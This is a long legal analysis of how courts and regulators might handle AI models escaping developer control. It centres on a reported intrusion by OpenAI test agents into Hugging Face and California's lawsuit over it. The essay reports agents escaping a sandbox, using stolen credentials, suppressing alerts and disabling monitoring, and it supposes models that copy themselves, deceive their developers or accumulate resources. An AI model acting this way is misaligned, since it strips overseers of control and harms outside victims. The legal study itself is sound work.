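The economic argument for these lawsuits is that a developer keeps the profits from a powerful model while other people bear much of the risk. Economists call this an externality, and their standard remedy is to make the developer pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) contrasts AI with climate change. A tax works best for carbon dioxide because emissions are easy to measure but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. Liability suits AI better because the risk created by a company's decision is hard to measure, but Weil, a law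 professor at Touro University, expects most of the resulting harm to be traceable to a particular system and its developer. In the copying case, an investigator could also trace the copy to its developer, but there would be no harm to charge for.

### The Hand formula

Most tort claims are for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner must take the precaution when B is less than P times L.

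Suppose extra containment work would cost a developer $1 million and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a careful company does the work. This comparison does not depend on whether the loss occurs, so a developer that skips the work is careless from that moment, even if its model never escapes. But a court will hear a case only if somebody has a loss to sue over.

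The incentive also weakens when the possible loss is far greater than the developer's worth. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $5 million. They would save money by skipping a $10 million precaution, even if it would prevent the entire $1 billion expected loss.

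Even a claimant with a clear injury may find carelessness hard to prove. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, that the claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that declining to build the system does not count. Carelessness is easier to prove in the July intrusion than in most cases, because OpenAI could have stopped the test in June.

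### Damage and the economic loss rule

A claimant in negligence must prove four elements: a duty of care owed by the defendant, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Even if a claimant could prove a breach in the copying or concealment case, the claim would fail because the claimant suffered no damage.

The economic loss rule also usually prevents claimants in negligence from recovering purely financial losses without an injury or damage to property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, partly because if the businesses could sue, their suppliers could too, with no obvious place to stop. Courts make exceptions mostly where the parties had a special relationship.

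In the break-in case, Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its servers, because it had to rebuild machines. Its spending on investigators looks more like financial loss, and courts disagree about whether data is property. If the site had gone offline for a week, the thousands of businesses that download models from it would probably have had no negligence claim against OpenAI.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more generous about losses, letting a hacked company recover what it spent responding to the intrusion if the total is at least $5,000 in a year. But the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. A court would have to treat the agents' purpose as the company's own, which would be a considerable step.

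### Standing in federal court

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. The claimant must have a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a judgment could remedy. Congress can give people a right to sue, but it cannot remove this requirement.

Courts have sometimes accepted a small risk as an injury. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2006), an environmental group objected that the government had allowed too much new production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The group's expert expected this production to cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers. The judges first dismissed the case because the annual risk to any one member was trivial. They changed their minds after the government's own expert explained that lifetime risk was the better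 measure. That risk was between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000, which meant two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would get cancer. This was enough for standing, though the group lost on the merits.

Nobody could make such a calculation for an escaped model. Scientists know how ultraviolet light causes skin cancer and can count the cases, but there is no record of past escapes from which to estimate deaths. The precedent has also been weaker since 2009, when the Supreme Court held that an association cannot sue on the basis of a statistical likelihood that some unnamed member will be harmed.

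In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups asked the U.S. Supreme Court to let them challenge a law on the surveillance of foreigners abroad. They believed the government would intercept their conversations with foreign contacts, but they could not prove it. The Court denied them standing by five votes to four. It held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on a chain of five uncertain events. The majority also rejected the argument that nobody could challenge the law if these groups could not, which had persuaded the European judges in *Klass*.

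The claimants in *Clapper* had also spent money to keep their conversations confidential. The Court held that they could not "manufacture standing" by paying to avoid a hypothetical harm. A hospital that bought new security software after hearing of an escaped model would face the same objection. The model would harm the hospital only if the escaped copy became active, targeted hospitals, selected this one and got in. The Court is reluctant to base standing on guesses about how independent decision-makers will use their judgement. In *Clapper* those decision-makers were officials and judges, but an AI model may be at least as hard to predict.

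The phrase "certainly impending" alarmed some environmental lawyers. Legal Planet's *Did the Supreme Court Just Shut the Courthouse Door on Environmental Plaintiffs* (2013) gives the example of a chemical that raises someone's risk of cancer a hundredfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Even then, the person will almost certainly not get cancer. In a 2014 case the Supreme Court confirmed that a "substantial risk" can also be enough, but it has not said how large that risk must be.

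The clearest ruling on claims for money is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, flagged people whose first and last names matched a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, without checking dates of birth or anything else. Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people after a car dealer refused to sell him a car because of the alert. A jury awarded each of them more than $7,300.

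The U.S. Supreme Court held that 1,853 class members had standing because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, which harmed their reputations. The other 6,332 lacked standing. Their files contained the same kind of false alert, but the company had not sent their reports to anyone in the period at issue. The Court compared these files to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. It also rejected the argument that the 6,332 could sue because they had been at risk, comparing them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely and has no grounds to sue.

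An idle copy of an AI model is legally much like the letter in the drawer. On claims for money, the Court has in effect sided with Perry and Bowen in the philosophical debate about risk. A claimant can still ask a court to prevent a harm, as long as the risk is imminent and substantial. Someone could therefore seek an order that the developer find and delete the copy, but would need evidence of what the copy was about to do.

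Congress could not solve this by giving everyone a right to sue. The Court said that if a statute gave every American a right to clean air and $100 from any business that broke a pollution law, unharmed people still could not sue under it in federal court. A statute that gave everyone $100 whenever a model escaped would fail for the same reason. Four justices dissented, arguing that Congress had given the 6,332 people a right to accurate files and that TransUnion had violated it.

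Article III does not bind state courts, and JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* noted that claimants might turn to them after the ruling. Suing in state court helps where a state statute lets people sue without proving a loss, but not in negligence, because state law also makes damage an element of that claim.

### Medical monitoring

Some states make an exception to the damage requirement for people who have been exposed to a poison but are not yet ill. A landfill in Jackson Township, New Jersey, contaminated the wells of several hundred residents. In 1987 the state's highest court let them recover the cost of regular medical tests but refused to compensate them for their increased risk of disease. The township had made the tests a present expense, but the judges thought the risk was too uncertain to value in money.

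Other courts have refused to award even the cost of medical tests. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected a lump sum for monitoring the health of a railway worker who had been exposed to asbestos but had no symptoms, because tens of millions of people might have had similar claims. That case concerned a federal statute on railway employees, and the states remain divided on whether to award monitoring costs.

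This doctrine is the closest American tort law comes to compensating people for a danger, and it suggests a similar claim for the cost of monitoring computer systems after an AI intrusion. After the July intrusion, customers whose credentials the agents might have seen had good reason to check their own systems. A court would have to extend the doctrine from bodies to computers, which the economic loss rule discourages. The copying case is harder still because claimants must show that they were exposed more than the public at large, which they cannot do if the copy has touched nobody's system.

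### Strict liability

People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The activity must be uncommon and create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" that reasonable care does not remove. Weil argues that courts could apply this rule to the training and use of AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control.

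Strict liability would spare claimants a long dispute about what a reasonable AI company does. Weil also expects it to encourage research, because negligence law requires only established precautions, while a strictly liable developer gains from inventing better ones.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung fear that Weil's approach to liability would discourage innovation. They see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil replies that liability deters only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that a government can subsidise research with wide public benefits. His reply is sound in theory, but it depends on courts putting roughly the right price on the risks.

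Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove damage. A tiger's owner must pay if the tiger bites a neighbour's hand, but not if it gets loose and hurts nobody. Because the rule covers physical harm, it would not obviously help Hugging Face either.

### Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil proposes making AI developers pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident that suggests such a risk. American courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation to punish and deter. He would charge developers at that point because the losses from a catastrophe would be too large for anyone to pay. The developer would go bankrupt, or there might be no working courts left to hear the claim.

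His *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for a claimant's award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes that nobody could compensate. CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable loss that the developer should have expected. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halved the claimant's expected harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average EP across all the compensable harms.

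The 1-in-100,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss makes N $1 billion. Suppose the same model had a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 million accident, and the accident happens. The expected compensable loss was $100,000, so the claimants' actual loss is 100 times what the developer should have expected. If the accident is of average relevance to the catastrophe, the added award is 100 times N, or $100 billion, which is 10,000 times the compensation. The award is so large because the developer had only a 1-in-100 chance of having to pay it. Before the accident, the expected award was $1 billion, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

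In Weil's own, more modest example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives an extra $20 million, 200 times the compensation for the harm they suffered. This calculation does not adjust for the chance that the accident would never have happened. Without that adjustment, the developer in the first example would pay $1 billion, so its expected cost beforehand would be only $10 million, a hundredth of the risk it created.

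Both awards would conflict with existing law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil admits most claimants could not prove. State courts or legislatures could change that rule, but not the constitutional limit on the amount. In 2003 the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million in a case where compensation was $1 million, and warned that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation in the first example would be $90 million, less than a thousandth of what the formula requires.

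A 1993 decision supports Weil's position. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. A $100 trillion loss divided equally among everyone alive is about $12,000 each, so a 1-in-100,000 chance of it is an expected loss of about 12 cents per person. Almost all of the $100 billion would therefore be for risks to people who are not parties to the case.

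Critics also doubt that a jury could estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model's abilities and of tendencies such as deception and power-seeking. He adds that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, although a jury's wrong estimate may bankrupt a company, while a regulator can revise its rule.

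A more serious weakness is that the proposal depends on an accident happening first. In the copying case the claimant's compensation is zero, so the formula gives zero, however dangerous the copy may be. The result is the same in the accumulation case. Weil concedes that liability works badly when smaller accidents, which he calls warning shots, are unlikely. He also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, which is why his formula gives so much weight to the connection between them.

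The July intrusion is a better test of the idea because its victim had modest, provable losses. A jury would have to decide what the attack revealed about the risk of catastrophe. Blocking the agents' route to the internet would have protected Hugging Face but might have done little about a model that misled its developers from inside the company. If so, the award would be smaller under Weil's formula.

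*Litigating Catastrophe* is more cautious about lawsuits in general. It argues that they reduce catastrophic risk when no regulatory scheme exists, the defendant created the risk and the suit addresses its underlying cause. Under the opposite conditions, they can increase the risk, for instance by burdening people trying to reduce it. A claim against a developer over an escaped model would probably help reduce the risk.

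### Insurance

An insurer has to assess the risk of an accident before it happens. Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover it nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not release the model. His proposal still includes this requirement, along with strict liability and punitive damages, according to an announcement of a talk he gave in February (Harvard College, 2026).

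Such a requirement would partly fill the gap in the copying case. An insurer that learned of an escaped copy could raise the premium or withdraw cover before the copy harmed anyone. But it would do so only if it expected to pay for harm the copy caused later, so the incentive still depends on enforceable claims.

HSB, part of the German reinsurer Munich Re, sells liability cover specifically for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). Ordinary policies may also pay for some AI losses, for example a professional policy when an AI system gives bad advice. The paper suggests that harm from a system that drifts from its instructions may need a special addition to the policy. It also warns that an insured company may take less care unless the law ties liability to factors such as the limits the company puts on a system.

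Other insurers would prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. Insurers can pay for house fires that happen one at a time, but one worry is that a fault in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day.

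General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so an idle copy of an AI would not trigger them even without an exclusion. Cyber policies pay for a policyholder's own response to an attack, so they fit the break-in case better. An insurer that reimbursed a hacked company could usually take over the company's claim against the developer, and would have the money and the motive to pursue it.

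Private insurers cannot cover existential risks, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls "obviously" uninsurable on the commercial market. The paper suggests that the government, which would have to step in after a disaster anyway, could charge developers a premium based on the risk they pose. Developers would pay it whether or not an accident ever occurred. This suits a danger that has not yet harmed anyone better than the other ideas in this area do, though it is closer to a tax than to a private lawsuit.

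*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) instead proposes following the nuclear industry's model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry insurance, but the law caps what they can owe. The paper proposes that AI developers alone should be liable for defined critical events, regardless of fault and up to a limit, so that insurers know the most they could have to pay. It notes that bankruptcy already limits liability in practice. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophe. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI safe. A writer in Lawfare proposes shared residual liability, under which the leading AI companies would jointly cover losses that one of them could not pay, giving each a reason to worry about the others' safety.

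### Shareholder claims

Shareholders have an advantage over everyone else in the copying case because their loss is a fall in the share price, which a court can measure and which can happen even if the event itself injured nobody.

In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and did not announce the flaw. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next reports that its risks had not materially changed. When the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, Alphabet's shares fell and investors sued. A federal appeals court allowed the main claims to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

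A developer could face a similar claim if it knew a copy of its model had escaped but told investors only that this could happen in future. Silence alone is usually not enough, because the main federal rule against securities fraud covers lies and half-truths but not pure omissions, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024. Investors must also show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

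These conditions make the concealment case difficult, because managers deceived by their own model may believe what they tell investors. The OpenAI message board raises a related problem. Some staff knew of it well before the company's leaders grasped its importance, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge counted as the company's. In the accumulation case, the model might be making money, and the share price could well rise on the news. Investors in a privately held company can also sue for fraud, but they have no daily market price to show what they lost.

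Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Containment is arguably as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

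Any damages go to the company, so it must have suffered a loss, such as a fine or the cost of a settlement. Delaware judges are more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring the law than for misjudging a business risk. In 2022 one judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The judge did so partly because the directors had not broken or knowingly ignored any cybersecurity law. A statute that required developers to contain their models and report escapes would make such a claim much stronger.

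## Public nuisance and consumer protection after the Hugging Face intrusion

Private claimants have to prove their own loss, but a government often does not. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue on behalf of the public to end a danger or stop a deceptive business practice. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on both grounds.

### What California alleges

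California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a state court in San Francisco, calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but removes them for experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

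Bonta also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This simplifies events, since OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials before they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July.

The complaint covers much more than the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents took data from Australian government websites, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems. Some of the agents reached employee records with names, addresses and dates of birth.

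In an allegation that closely matches the concealment case, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta had served a subpoena at the end of September. He alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested any of this yet. But many of the central facts come from OpenAI's own reports, so the two sides may argue more about the law than about what the agents did.

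The complaint's title page cites California's public nuisance and unfair competition statutes, but not SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the danger and change its practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to return money that people and organisations lost, and each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company, to pay $2,500 for each of its violations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he is also seeking monetary damages, but the title page does not mention them.

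### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that injures health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, so that it interferes with the enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons", even if some suffer more than others. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way, but section 3494 lets an authorised public official have it abated (ended or cleaned up) without showing such an injury.

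In a 1997 case about a street gang in San Jose, the California Supreme Court held that an interference is a public nuisance only if it is both substantial and unreasonable. It is substantial if it does significant harm, and unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

The state's most useful precedent concerns lead paint. Ten California cities and counties sued three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a finding that the companies had created a public nuisance. The companies had known the paint was dangerous, and the local governments did not have to identify each house that contained it. The judges described housing as an essential community resource, like water or electricity. A court could easily say the same of the internet. The trial judge had ordered the companies to put $1.15 billion into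 a fund to remove the hazard. The appeals court limited the order to houses built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

Other courts have rejected similar claims. In 2008 Rhode Island's highest court threw out a verdict against lead paint manufacturers because they no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children, and because a child's injury at home did not involve a right shared by the public. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers, but the state's highest court overturned the award in 2021. It held that public nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products, and that the company could not control its products after selling them.

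Opioid lawsuits in California had mixed results. In 2021 a judge in Orange County ruled for four drug makers because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. The next year a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for filling suspicious prescriptions without checking them properly. Walgreens ran the pharmacies itself, so its conduct was much easier to connect to the harm than the manufacturers' marketing.

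OpenAI is more like Walgreens in this respect. When its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was running them on its own computers, not selling them as a product, and could have stopped them at any time if it had known about the attack. The objections that defeated Rhode Island and Oklahoma therefore have little force against California. They are a greater threat to Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, that suit also includes a public nuisance claim, but its examples are a teenager's suicide and a mass shooting, which followed conversations with a product already on sale.

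### Whether danger alone is enough

In the lead paint and opioid cases, people had already been poisoned or become addicted. California can likewise point to organisations whose systems the agents entered. But Bonta also asks the court to act against future danger. He argues that people who use computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Federal judges in *Clapper* refused to let private claimants sue over such costs, but an attorney general bringing a nuisance claim in a state court does not have to meet the federal standing test.

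Courts have sometimes ended a nuisance before it hurt anyone. In the 1970s a company buried toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in the village of Wilsonville, Illinois, with state permits. The villagers' experts expected the ground to sink and the chemicals to leak, and one warned of an explosion. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to close the site and remove the waste because serious injury was highly probable.

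One of the judges, Howard Ryan, would have gone further. He thought that the more severe a possible injury is, the less probable it needs to be before a court steps in. Germany's Constitutional Court had decided something similar about nuclear reactors three years earlier. Ryan's approach would help California, since nobody can show that a catastrophe caused by an escaped model is highly probable. But he was writing only for himself, and Illinois decisions do not bind California judges.

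Danger alone can therefore be enough in principle, but a court would want good evidence of it. California has better evidence than most claimants would, because the same company's agents have repeatedly escaped and some have attacked strangers.

OpenAI's best defence may be that its tests are useful and would reveal little with all safeguards switched on. If a court made such tests too risky for developers to run, they might release models whose abilities they did not understand. This is a serious argument for testing, but a weaker one for testing in a sandbox that agents can escape. A court could let the tests continue on condition that OpenAI isolates them properly and stops them when agents get out. It would be harder to write that order precisely enough for the company to follow, because judges have no agreed standard for containing an AI model.

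### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, covers much more than competition. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and each of the three adjectives is a separate ground for a claim.

An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. Vinyas (2026) explains in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Bonta uses the alleged public nuisance as that other violation. The unfair competition claim thus adds financial penalties to the nuisance claim, but the part that depends on the nuisance fails if there was none.

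Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Many weigh its harm against its usefulness, much as they do in nuisance cases. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. As in his nuisance claim, he is arguing that OpenAI put the public in danger.

To prove fraudulent practices under this law, the state must show that OpenAI made a statement likely to deceive the public. It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the statement or lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran "under strict control and with constant oversight" while it was breaking its own policies. If OpenAI gave such assurances and they were untrue, it broke the law even if no agent accessed another company's server.

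A company can be liable under consumer protection law for saying that its monitoring works when it doesn't, even if the company believed the claim. Shareholders would struggle to win a case over the same claim if the company's own model had deceived its managers.

OpenAI could answer that its statements were too vague for anyone to rely on, or that they contributed to a public debate, which the constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made the second argument after a campaigner, Marc Kasky, sued it over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled against Nike because the company was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. OpenAI's promises about how it tests models are quite similar to Nike's about how its suppliers made shoes. A technical report written for other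 researchers would be harder to treat as advertising.

Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him. Until 2004 anyone could sue under the law on behalf of the public, which made it a true *actio popularis*. Voters then changed it so that private claimants must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The attorney general does not have to meet this condition.

Days before Bonta sued, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and must be stopped. To sue under that law, the groups will have to show that they themselves lost money or property. A 2023 decision may help them. The California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because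 the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The groups might argue that they also had to divert staff to deal with the companies' conduct, but time spent preparing the lawsuit would not count.

### What the penalties could amount to

The penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each person who had seen a misleading statement counted as one violation, and 10 million Californians had seen one, the maximum would be $25 billion for each defendant.

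A judge can set penalties for deception far below the maximum, but they can still be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, calculated from the number of brochures and other communications.

Stanciuc reports that the state also seeks disgorgement, in which a company gives up the profit it made from unlawful conduct. Unlike returning money to victims, disgorgement does not require anyone to have lost money. A state law in force since 2024 lets the attorney general ask for it in unfair competition cases. However, the company earned nothing directly from the July test, so the state would have to connect OpenAI's profits to unsafe testing in general or to the promises about safety.

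### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone reports that he also said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

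He is right that the problem is wider, as the incidents at Anthropic and Meta show. But a company cannot usually defend itself by showing that others did the same. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled on a case in which two tugboats had no working radio to receive the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Hand held these owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

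The reply is stronger as an argument about remedies. If a court restricts only OpenAI, its competitors can carry on with similar tests, and the public will be only a little safer. The campaign groups' suit against five companies would avoid this problem if the groups can show standing.

### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Before California objected, 15 other attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show that they were safe. They thought OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. The letter was not binding, and only a court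 could enforce the demand to stop the tests. But the attorneys general put the burden of proving safety on the developer, much as a licensing system would.

Eight states, five of which had signed the August letter along with three others that may have had different priorities, sued OpenAI in October.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares many of the claims in the suits against OpenAI to those that states had recently settled with Meta. The suits concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, so they add little on loss of control.

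The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

The FTC's rule on deception resembles California's. A statement must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, but nobody has to have lost anything. The FTC's rule on unfairness is stricter. Under a 1994 statute, a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

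People who have never dealt with OpenAI can hardly avoid its agents, so the dispute would be about whether the injury is substantial. The FTC's 1980 policy statement counts a small harm to many people as substantial, as well as a significant risk of concrete harm, but it excludes speculative harm.

The case of LabMD, a medical laboratory in Atlanta, left it unclear whether the FTC can act when harm is possible but improbable. A file with details of about 9,300 patients had been available on a file-sharing network, but there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 because harm was possible but not probable. The commissioners reversed that decision, reasoning that a low probability can be enough if the possible injury is large. In 2016, a federal appeals court doubted that "likely" in the FTC Act could include something improbable.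 Two years later, it threw out the FTC's order for a different reason, which was that the order told LabMD to have reasonable security without saying what to do. An order to keep AI models under reasonable control could fail in the same way.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first breach of this general ban. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

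### Computer crime without a criminal

If a person had broken into Hugging Face as the agents did, prosecutors would have charged them with computer crime. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute, requires intentional access for both convictions and civil claims. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person meant to get access and knew it was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

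The closest precedent is a worm, a program that copies itself, which Robert Morris released in 1988 when he was a graduate student. It multiplied across the early internet much faster than he had expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into the computers.

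Unlike OpenAI, a developer who deliberately sent out a model to copy itself onto other people's machines would be in Morris's position, even if the model spread further than planned. Some of the Act's offences cover reckless damage, but they still require intentional access. Prosecutors could try to show that staff knew the agents were breaking into outside systems and let them continue. The decision to continue the June run is not enough to show this, because the alert concerned one of OpenAI's own services.

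Prosecutors also cannot easily use the agents' intentions. A company can be guilty because of what its employees did and intended, but an AI agent is not an employee, and no court has treated one as having a guilty mind. Civil law is more flexible. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Bonta similarly treats the agents' use of stolen credentials and false identities as OpenAI's own deceptive acts.

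### If the agents had never entered Hugging Face

If the agents had got onto the internet, as they did in May, but had never entered anyone else's systems, the claim about deceptive promises would be almost unchanged. The message board and the unauthorised internet access would already contradict any assurance of strict control. The state could still seek penalties and an order to correct the statements, but it could not ask for money to be returned to victims, because there would be none.

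The claims based on danger would be much weaker. California would have to prove a public nuisance from what the agents could have done, and a judge might well require the high probability of injury that the Illinois court found at Wilsonville. Unfairness claims under state or federal law would face much the same difficulty. The allegation that the agents used stolen credentials would mostly disappear, and there would be no computer crime.

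The state would also have struggled to find out about the incident if there had been no outside victim. Bonta opened his investigation after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the attack public, and without such a victim he would probably have needed a whistleblower.

The same division applies to the copying case. An idle copy on a rented server does not obstruct anyone's property, so a nuisance claim would need strong evidence of what the model could do next. If the developer had promised customers that its models could not leave its data centres, that promise would be false as soon as the copy started running. In the concealment case, a developer that advertised reliable monitoring would be open to the same kind of consumer protection claim, even if the model had fooled the developer's own staff.

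Deception law is useful but selective because it punishes a developer only for what it said about the danger. A developer that promised nothing could run the same tests without breaking this part of the law. Companies might respond by saying less about safety, though that would be harder where a statute requires them to publish their safety plans.

Public nuisance and consumer protection law mostly do not cover the accumulation case. A model that sells services and pays its bills does not interfere with a public right in any way that courts have recognised. An attorney general could act if the model deceived its customers, for instance by posing as a human consultant, but the case would be about the deception. If the model told customers what it was and delivered what they had paid for, the attorney general would have little to allege.

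## State statutes on catastrophic risk in California and New York

California sued OpenAI under its general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, although it also has a statute on the most capable AI models. That statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026 and lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the possible causes of a catastrophe. But a developer must report a loss of control to the state only if it has killed or injured someone, and the Hugging Face intrusion did neither.

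### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

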